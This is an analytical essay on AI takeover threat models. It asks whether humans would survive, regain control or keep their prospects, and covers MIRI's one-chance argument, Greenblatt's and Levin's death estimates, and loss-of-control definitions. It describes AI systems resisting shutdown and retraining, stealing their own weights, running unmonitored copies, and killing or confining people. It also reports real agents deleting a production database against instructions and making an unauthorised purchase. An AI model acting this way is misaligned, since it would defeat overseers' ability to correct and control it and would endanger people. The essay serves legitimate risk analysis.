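# Surviving an AI failure versus regaining control after it

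## The claim that humanity gets only one chance, and three meanings of "recovery"

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence argue that humanity will get only one chance to build it safely. Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and engineers use what they learn to build the next one. But these researchers say that nobody could recover from the first serious failure of an AI system strong enough to overpower its makers. "Recover" can mean three things here: that people survive the failure, that they regain the power to direct or switch off the AI systems that escaped them, or that humanity regains the future it had before, with most of the same good outcomes within reach. A population can live through a disaster but remain subject to whatever caused it, or end up in charge despite terrible losses.

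The best-known advocates of the one-chance argument work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025) that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out in 2000 to build an artificial superintelligence. He soon began warning against building one.

### Misaligned AI, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A system does not have to have feelings to have aims. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and switches to another plan when one is blocked. A system has an aim in this sense if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome.

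An AI system's aims can go astray because nobody writes them in. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into repetitive mathematical structures, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text. The weights determine what the system does, but no engineer can tell from them how it will behave. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. Training might likewise leave an AI system with aims that match its developers' wishes in the laboratory but depart from them elsewhere. How far the comparison holds is open to dispute. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try some clever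 test cases and make changes.

The one-chance argument concerns superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. As a lower bound, MIRI suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI grants that this would not produce two hundred years of technology each week, because experiments take time, but claims that such a nation would still move fast enough to beat everyone else, much as a modern army would beat a medieval one.

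Whatever an AI system's final aim, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps that aim unchanged and controls more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different aims lead to the same intermediate steps. People can switch the system off, retrain it or build a rival, so it would have a reason to fight them even if it didn't hate them.

If those steps succeed, the result is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power over the world's affairs. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell such a story in their 2025 book. In Kraus's summary, an AI system called Sable steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and only later improves itself into a full superintelligence. Kraus thinks several of these steps would be easier to block than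 they are in the story. For instance, better security at AI companies might stop the theft, and better security at the laboratories might stop the pandemic.

A takeover does not by definition involve people dying. Extinction is a further claim, and MIRI gives further reasons for it. The AI systems might use up the air, sunlight and food that people need. They might remove humans as possible builders of a competing system. Or their factories might produce so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months. According to Collier, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination and inclined towards it, but they are more divided over whether extinction would follow.

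The last of the basic terms is decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. The term describes only what a system could do, so a well-aligned superintelligence might hold such an advantage for centuries and never use it. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) writes the outcome in its definition as "kill/disempower". Grouping the two does no harm when the only question is whether the AI would win, but it obscures a lot when the question is what happens to people afterwards.

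### The premise as its authors put it in 2022 and 2025

The single-shot premise is the claim that the first failure with AI able to overpower humanity leaves no second attempt. Yudkowsky gave it its standard form in 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The third item on the list, quoted here from the copy on MIRI's website, concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky writes that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI with a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level "kills everybody on Earth" and "we don't get to try again".

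One of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system can design self-replicating molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Another can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that developers can learn useful lessons from weaker systems, but says that once they run the stronger ones, they "can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". If people could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed everything, he thinks they would find out within a century which ideas worked. He attributes most of the danger to the fact that they cannot go back.

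If humanity gets only one chance, developers cannot rely on trial and error, the method by which people have solved most hard technical problems, and must succeed by foresight alone.

Item 3, though, combines the claim that everyone dies with the claim that there is no second attempt. If everyone dies, there can be no second attempt, but a conquered population that survives gets none either. Elsewhere in the same text, Yudkowsky seems to care only about the deaths. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes, and he adds that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, provided that it carried out the engineering task he thinks necessary to stop others from building a lethal one. Read literally, the remark about survivors would count permanent AI rule over a living population as a success. He probably did not mean that.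 He was stressing how little he was asking for, and how far he thought the field was from achieving it. But the remark shows how little the difference between surviving and staying in charge mattered to him there. An introduction that MIRI later placed before the list mentions both losing control and dying, saying that an AGI that does not care about human welfare is very likely to want "to disempower and wipe out humanity".

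The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted by Kraus). *Book Review*, on the discussion site LessWrong, insists that they mean this literally, and the reviewer would only add a "probably". Collier quotes the line "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" for the premise that humanity gets only one chance.

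The difference between two periods, which the book calls Before and After, is what makes a test real. As worded in a comment under *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the AI in the first period can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Yudkowsky and Soares explain in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, why good behaviour in the first period proves little about the second. If you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, you could first try him out as mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his conduct about what he would do with an army.

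This definition leaves a gap between Before and After. A system leaves Before as soon as it can resist correction, but it reaches After only when it can kill everyone. A system that nobody can retrain or shut down, but that still could not wipe out humanity, belongs to neither. The supplement distinguishes the two abilities when it describes an AI powerful enough to kill you "or, separately, to resist being aligned", but the title and the thesis mention only death.

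Their allies' wording is no more consistent. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it, and calls the problem "global, lethal, and irreversible". It later uses the phrase "dead or disempowered". Yudkowsky himself, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), returned to "everyone is dead and you don't get to try again".

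Critics of the premise have mostly focused on what people can learn before the critical failure, rather than on what they could still do to recover after it. Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, developers will have more than one chance, because they can learn from systems only a little weaker than the dangerous ones. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first that are past the point of no return. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that people may learn something useful from a weaker system that tries to take over and fails, but they will still have no experience with one that would have succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that recovery after the critical failure would be impossible because nobody would be left.

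### One failure with three endings

An invented case helps distinguish the three meanings. A company trains an AI system to manage computing facilities. The system copies itself into data centres in dozens of countries before anyone notices that its aims differ from those the company intended. Governments try to switch it off, but by then it runs power grids, communications and some weapons, and a war follows.

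In ending A, everyone dies.

In ending B, the war stops after a few months and most people survive. AI systems then rule forever. People farm and marry, and may even elect town councils, but nothing they decide can change who rules or what sort of AI the rulers build.

In ending C, a billion people die, roughly one in eight of those now alive. After a year, soldiers and engineers shut down the last copy of the system, and governments begin to rebuild.

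Survival here means only that some humans remain alive after the failure, whatever their condition or power.

People have regained control if they can again direct, correct or stop the AI systems that escaped them, and can decide what anyone builds next. A government that destroyed the escaped system but could not prevent a neighbour from training another one like it would not have regained control, because it would meet only the first condition.

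One meaning of "recovery" is that humanity regains its long-run prospects. These are the range of futures still open to it, together with their expected value, which is how good each future would be, weighted by how likely it is. Philosophers call the destruction of most of these prospects an existential catastrophe, though they also have more exact definitions.

| | Did humans survive? | Did they regain control? | Did their prospects return? |
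|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | No | No | No |
| Ending B | Yes | No, and they never will | Probably not, though much depends on how the AI systems rule |
| Ending C | Yes, about seven in eight | Yes, after a year | Possibly |

Extinction settles all three questions, which may be why writers who expect it see little need to separate them. The other two endings are harder to classify. In Ending B, humans are permanently disempowered. They survive but never again decide the course of their civilisation. If the AI systems kept people healthy and content for a million years, some would say that the future had kept much of its value, even though no human chose it. Others would call it comfortable captivity and count humanity's prospects as lost.

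Ending C is also uncertain because the story stops before we learn what the rebuilt governments do next. They might never give up their wartime emergency powers, they might train a similar system ten years later and lose to it, or they might study what went wrong and do better. We can't tell which from the death toll. Ending C could easily kill more people than ending B, but it is the only one of the three endings that leaves people able to try again.

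"Kills everybody on Earth" describes only ending A, while "we don't get to try again" describes both A and B. Neither phrase fits ending C, so a defender of the single-shot premise has to show either that C will not happen or that the premise was never about systems that can lose such a war. To deprive developers of trial and error, the premise may have to rule out any survivors at all, survivors who take back control, or a recovery of humanity's long-run prospects. How much more the defender has to show depends on which of these it must rule out.

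## Human survival after an AI takeover

Ending B leaves most people alive under permanent AI rule, but researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive a real takeover. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that "with high probability" no one would survive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a one in four chance of killing everyone.

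### What counts as surviving

Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and the takeover is the cause. Extinction would not count if a comet killed the survivors or if they made a free and informed decision to have no more children.

Greenblatt uses an unusual definition of death. He does not count people as dead if they agreed to become uploads, which are digital copies of their brains that run on computers. He does count them as dead if an AI system uploads them without their consent and they would object even after thinking it over. He also counts people as dead if an AI system alters their minds so much that they become somebody else. If an AI system rewired every brain to approve of it, all of humanity would be dead by this definition, even though their bodies would still be alive.

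Strictly speaking, humanity is not extinct while one person is alive. People usually mean more than that by human survival. They may mean a self-sustaining population, with enough people, food and freedom to raise children who raise children of their own. Or they may mean a society whose members can talk to each other, pass on what they know and carry out plans together. Individuals can live without a self-sustaining population or a society, but a society needs a population to sustain it.

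Suppose that an AI system lets everyone grow old in comfort but prevents all births. Some people would live for another century, but there would be no self-sustaining population. By Greenblatt's definition, humanity would go extinct, because the last person would die well within the 300 years. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* counted such cases differently. The commenter first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, and later at about 20 percent, but did not count it as killing if the AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and civilisation then ended.

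*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, which excludes extinction through falling birth rates. Killing "almost all" humans could still leave many survivors. If an AI system killed 99 percent of the people now alive, about 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Two researchers who expect the same events can therefore publish very different numbers if one estimates the chance of extinction and the other estimates the chance of omnicide or the expected number of deaths.

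### Why a takeover might kill people

An AI system might kill people to help it win. People could still threaten a system only a little stronger than humanity by launching missiles at it, sabotaging its equipment or building a rival, and a pandemic would prevent most of this. Greenblatt therefore expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people than stronger ones, which could be sure of winning without a massacre. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more misaligned systems there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from a pandemic.

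Survivors could still build a rival after the AI system had won, and Soares argues that killing them would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replied that guarding every person with several AIs would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

Greenblatt finds human coups somewhat reassuring because they usually kill only a small part of the population. His critics object that a coup leader wants subjects to rule, while an AI system would have no use for any. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he answers that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens, and that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. He points to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AI systems kill people only at the end, when it makes almost no difference to their chances of success. An earlier massacre would have provoked a stronger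 human response, and the systems could gain power by waiting. This seems right for a system that can safely wait, but it is less reassuring if several misaligned systems are racing each other.

Industrial expansion could kill everyone as a side effect, as MIRI also warns. An AI system that builds as fast as it can might boil the oceans, and Soares adds that it might burn plants and animals for energy, or freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with collectors. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story of this kind without a violent seizure of power. Robots win legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops and replace them, and most people starve within a few years. The machines kill some violent protesters, but nobody in the story sets out to kill humanity.

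An AI system might also want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to death. Its training material contains a lot about humans, so it could end up with aims about humans in particular. It might also take people hostage, threatening to harm them to get something from someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely. He expects that an AI system that reflected on its aims would settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

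### Why it might spare them

An AI system that could expand into space would give up very little by sparing people. The main loss would come from delay, because the universe is expanding and a later start puts a few more distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AI systems would eventually have.

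However, a superintelligence would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to let that light through would be like asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. He could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. People could not count on trading their labour for the light either, because a superintelligence could probably produce more with it than they could.

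Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI system with effectively all power would kill everyone. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether the system would be completely indifferent, because its training might leave it with slight concern for people. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, puts the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50 percent than to 99. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and that human societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well.

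Others might also offer the AI system something in exchange for keeping people alive, such as aliens it meets who care about species like ours. Greenblatt also relies on acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. If a distant civilisation rewarded AI systems that spare their makers, an AI system that predicted this might spare its makers to get the reward. This works only if the system takes such reasoning seriously, which Greenblatt admits is not obvious. Soares has said that one version of the idea looks like mumbo-jumbo to him.

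An AI system with a slight motive to spare people might still not act on it. The system might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. It might be competing with other AI systems, so that stopping to protect people would make it lose a large share of what it could gain, rather than a billionth. Or it might simply neglect to do it, just as human organisations hardly ever attend to their smallest priorities.

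### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. He sees an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to do so, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and saves people.

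He then allows a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. A motive that large would probably outweigh impatience or competition, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. The product is now 0.85 times 0.85, or 0.72. He raises it slightly because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, which he guesses includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

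He estimates the other two causes directly.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that it kills a large share of people |
| The AI wants people dead | 4% | A further 4% chance that it kills many |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | With those cases included, about 25% of people die on average |

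The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. Strictly, they should not be added, because that double-counts cases in which more than one cause would lead to extinction. If the causes are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22 percent. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the three estimates.

Greenblatt thinks about 35 percent of people die in the remaining 75 percent of cases. He does not show how he gets this number, but his other figures give nearly the same result. If humanity survives, expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average, the takeover itself about 21 percent, and an AI that wants people dead perhaps 3 percent. The chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64 percent, so about 36 percent die.

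Expected deaths are then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half of all people. This figure averages very different outcomes, so Greenblatt is not predicting that a takeover would kill half of humanity.

The calculation depends most on Greenblatt's estimate of an 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little about humans. A commenter on the notes put that chance at 10 to 15 percent at most. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's and everything else stayed the same, expansion would kill most or all people in nearly nine cases out of ten.

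Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that expansion kills most people, or does something as bad to them, at about 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. He also guessed that about 60 percent of his case for slight caring rests on trade, so much of the hope of survival in his estimate depends on beings who may not exist.

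### Would slight caring be enough?

Another commenter objected that an AI could care slightly about people and still give them nothing. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Now suppose that preserving the Earth requires an AI system to give up one galaxy. That may be only a billionth of what it could reach, but it is still a hundred billion stars. A system that mildly prefers a world with people will give up the galaxy only if it values the people more than whatever else it could do there. The commenter concluded that slight caring is not enough to save people by default, unless the system also values variety or values each extra galaxy less than the last.

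Greenblatt replied that he meant something stronger. By slight caring, he means being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. People seem to care in this way. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this describes humans well but is a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

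Greenblatt's reply answers the logical objection, but it makes his 85 percent estimate harder to believe. The estimate has to be the chance that an AI system would give up a fixed share of its enormous resources to keep people alive, or that someone else would give it enough reason to. It can't just be the chance that the system has some fondness for people.

The AI system might also care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not in the way that matters." They argue that a system that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and get rid of the originals. People who preserve a landscape often change it to suit their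 own tastes, and he expects AI systems to treat humanity the same way. Greenblatt thinks training could by default produce concern for what existing people actually want. Soares thinks getting even a little of that concern into a very capable system would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Soares is less certain about extinction than the title of his book suggests. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls it plausible that an AI would store human brain states and sell them to aliens, and says he is not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo. He has not thought much about this possibility because he considers it unimportant next to the loss of the rest of the universe. He also expects every plausible route to such a future to involve something he would call death. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore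 partly about what will happen and partly about what counts as death.

### Levin's estimate of 89 percent

John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a third or a half.

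The point about defences is good and makes a war that kills a billion people and ends in a clear human victory look less likely. The airliner comparison, which Levin calls loose, is weaker because physics determines how many passengers die in a crash, while an AI system in full control could choose how many people to keep alive. Resistance gives the AI a reason to kill people only if it poses a threat. If the AI has already won when it starts to wreck the climate, it can move people out of the way whether they fight or not.

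Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its own interests at all. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. If future systems are similar, they might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. This is a problem for Greenblatt's estimate, in which irrationality is one of several minor obstacles to sparing people.

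Levin gives a 29 percent chance that humanity dies out or that a tiny fraction lives on in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. He doesn't show his calculation, but (29 + 4) / (29 + 8) gives 89 percent if the whole 63 percent is cases without a takeover and an average of half of all people die in the 8 percent. He therefore seems to assume that hardly any takeover would kill fewer than 1 percent of people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, expected deaths would fall to about 70 percent. His 29 percent also combines extinction with captivity, so it can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 percent.

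All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or can test a sample of future superintelligences to see how many spare humans. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. Writing the steps down helps readers find the guess they disagree with, but it doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

Greenblatt and Levin both say that the difference between their estimates should not much affect what people do about AI. A commenter under Soares's essay thought that it matters for honesty. They said that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be wrong to tell them falsely that they will almost certainly die. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and guessed that most people would find, on reflection, that they cared about more than pleasant lives for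 themselves and those close to them.

### Life in a shelter, or as an upload

Suppose that an AI system expands its industry until it can build enough shelters for everyone, pauses for a few weeks to move people in, and then boils the oceans. Greenblatt describes roughly this sequence in the comments as a way for an AI to keep people alive without giving up much. Individuals would survive, and so would a population if the shelters had room for children. It is much less clear that a society able to act would survive. The inhabitants could hold meetings and teach their children physics, but they would depend on the AI system for air, and it would decide whether they could leave.

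This outcome does not count as extinction by Greenblatt's definition, and it might involve no deaths. The estimated 75 percent chance of avoiding extinction therefore includes outcomes in which life does not go on as before. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably also take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. But a shelter would take even less, and an AI with only a very slight motive to keep humans alive might provide nothing more.

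Suppose the AI system scans everyone's brain without asking, destroys the bodies and runs the copies in a pleasant simulated town. After a month, Ann is glad that it did. Her neighbour Tom is horrified, and would still be horrified however long he thought about it. By Greenblatt's definition, Ann survived and Tom died, although the same thing happened to both. This result is odd, but it would also be odd to tell Ann that she is dead, or Tom that his opinion of what happened to him doesn't count. If the system stores the scans and never runs them, Greenblatt counts both as dead.

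Consent is not always clear either. A commenter imagined an AI system that makes people choose between death, a bare shelter and a far more comfortable life as an upload. Most would choose to become uploads, but it is hard to call that free consent. Greenblatt said that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change his numbers much, because he thinks keeping bodies alive takes only slightly more resources than scanning brains. But he also said that doubts about what counts as extinction explained much of his later pessimism, so the definition may matter more than his first answer implies.

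Ann and Tom's survival makes little difference to whether there can be a second attempt. Anyone who survives a takeover starts out with no power. The people in the shelters can't retrain the AI system, switch it off or stop it from building another. The uploads are worse off, because whoever runs the computer can pause or edit them. Neither group can correct the failure unless it somehow regains power.

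## What it means to be in control, and to lose control

People who live in a shelter run by an AI system have survived, but they have lost control. That judgment depends on what control they had before, and on whether it still counts as lost if they could regain it only by accepting terrible harm.

### Definitions with and without recovery in them

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of research on AI risks by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term has the same meaning here.

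Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two earlier definitions of loss of control. In the 2025 edition of the same review, loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but its definition does not mention recovery.

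Read literally, the Code's definition covers incidents that have already happened. A coding AI deleted a company's entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking when its user only wanted to know the cheapest option. People could not reliably direct either system at that moment, but they did not have to fight it for control afterwards. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters had such cases in mind, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

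The 2025 wording is stricter, but "no clear path" describes what people can see at the time, and they may be wrong. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The system resists removal, but people eventually take the machines offline and a slow recovery begins. A path to recovery existed, although it was far from clear at the start.

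The 2026 wording avoids this problem because it depends on how hard control is to regain, whether or not anyone can see how to do it. But it puts "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the same category, and these have opposite implications for the one-chance argument. There will be no second attempt if regaining control is impossible, but there may be one, after a horrible war, if it is extremely costly. So showing that humanity would lose control in the 2026 sense does not show that humanity would never get it back.

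Other definitions remove this gap by making the loss total. The *Gladstone Action Plan* (Harris et al., 2024) describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Recovery from such a loss of control is impossible by definition. The dispute then becomes whether such a loss will ever happen, and a reader who misses this shift may mistake the definition for evidence about recovery.

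### Control as setting and reaching goals

None of these definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or the result of a fair lottery, because winning is luck.

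The definition separates an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which is whatever the entity uses to reach them. A person, a company or a government can be an entity, and so can an AI that behaves as if it wants things. Chin and colleagues define a function, f(g, s), that gives "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably achieve it. An entity controls a goal if the function gives "yes" for at least one system available to it. It can therefore control a goal without controlling everything the goal depends on, just as a shepherd with a good dog can control where the flock goes without controlling where each sheep steps.

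Being in control then has four requirements.

Being in control requires being able to set goals and, just as importantly, to change them. A dead driver cannot set any goals, and a deadlocked parliament cannot set goals on the issue that divides it. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, and may lose it by insisting on the original plan.

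Staying in control requires a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks what the intervention did. Humanity managed this with the ozone layer. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. One broken part can ruin the loop. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew lost control of the aircraft.

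The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets, and called this requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may not stop a thousand at once. Only the responses a system will actually use count, and these may be fewer than the ones available to it. For example, an off switch adds nothing if officials are afraid to use it because hospitals run on the same computers.

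**Aligned subsystems.** The parts have to pursue goals that serve the whole. If a delivery driver steals his truck and its cargo, he is in control of his own goals, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. This can happen even when the truck and the driver are both functioning perfectly.

In the invented case that leads to endings A, B and C, the AI system starts out like this driver, as a capable part of a company with aims of its own. Nobody notices in time, which is a failure of sensing. Once the system has copied itself into data centres in dozens of countries, its makers also run out of responses, because shutting down one data centre leaves the others running. Fixing only one of these faults would not restore control. If engineers located every copy, they would still need a way to switch the copies off.

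The requirements can also conflict. A company that gives its drivers no discretion can keep them in line more easily, but they can't take another road when the usual one floods. Chin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between alignment and variety, and conclude that nobody has absolute control. Regaining control therefore has to mean being able to steer well enough, rather than controlling everything perfectly.

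### Control over AI and control over what people want

Most writers on the subject use "losing control" to mean that people lose control of the AI. Chin and colleagues are more interested in whether people can still get the things they care about, such as food and friendship. They complain that others often assume, without explaining how, that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of everything else.

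People can lose control over things they care about without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges may become unable to settle cases properly, even if every tool that produced it did what its user wanted. Conversely, people might be unable to correct an AI system and still eat well, see their friends and raise their children, because the system does not interfere.

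It is debatable whether people in that position are in control of their lives. Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as reliable. They also treat changing one's goals as a way of staying in control, as when a job applicant gives up looking for work and claims benefits instead. A population that learned to want only what its AI rulers allowed would reach nearly all its goals and might therefore seem very much in control, which is an awkward result. The paper offers part of an answer by describing humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. The contented population no longer has that capacity, but asking people whether they got what they wanted would not reveal the loss.

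A claim about control has to specify who is in control, and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. The ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the collision ruptured five. The captain lost his ship and his life. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but they reached America alive, so they still achieved the goals that mattered most to them. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, almost everyone might have done the same. Asking only whether "control" was lost that night would miss these differences.

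The same is true of AI. A farmer might still decide what to plant even if her government could not pass a law without an AI system's permission. If a few people ruled everyone else through obedient AI systems, almost everybody would have lost control of their country. Neither edition's definition would cover this case, because the systems would not be outside "anyone's control".

Control is especially hard to define for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority, no agreed list of goals and no control loop that anyone designed, and which may lose its influence gradually as people delegate more to AI. Some sceptics say that people never had control over AI and so cannot lose it. The international effort to protect the ozone layer suggests that humanity can sometimes direct its own course, but the sceptics are right about one part of regaining control, the power to decide what anyone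 builds next. No government can now prevent every other country from training a dangerous system, so survivors who won that power would have more control than people had before the failure. It still makes sense to require that power for regaining control, because survivors with only as much control as before could lose to the next system in the same way.

Losing control is not always a disaster, and it often ends when someone fixes the fault. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive on time, or the same skid may kill him. Trying too hard to recover can do more harm than the original failure. A car driver who brakes to stop a skid may send the car into a spin. A government that uses an army to watch its border while it repairs an unreliable AI surveillance system may start a war with a nervous neighbour.

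### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system from doing more damage and any process it has already set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones back up, so a loss of control can end, in their sense, without anyone restoring what it destroyed.

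They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** does some harm, but people can stop it easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Their main example is human extinction.

A review of 130 works, done to see which scenarios worry researchers, found 40 that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The other eight, which included pandemics, a war and infrastructure failures, were in the bounded category.

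They placed the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100 with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

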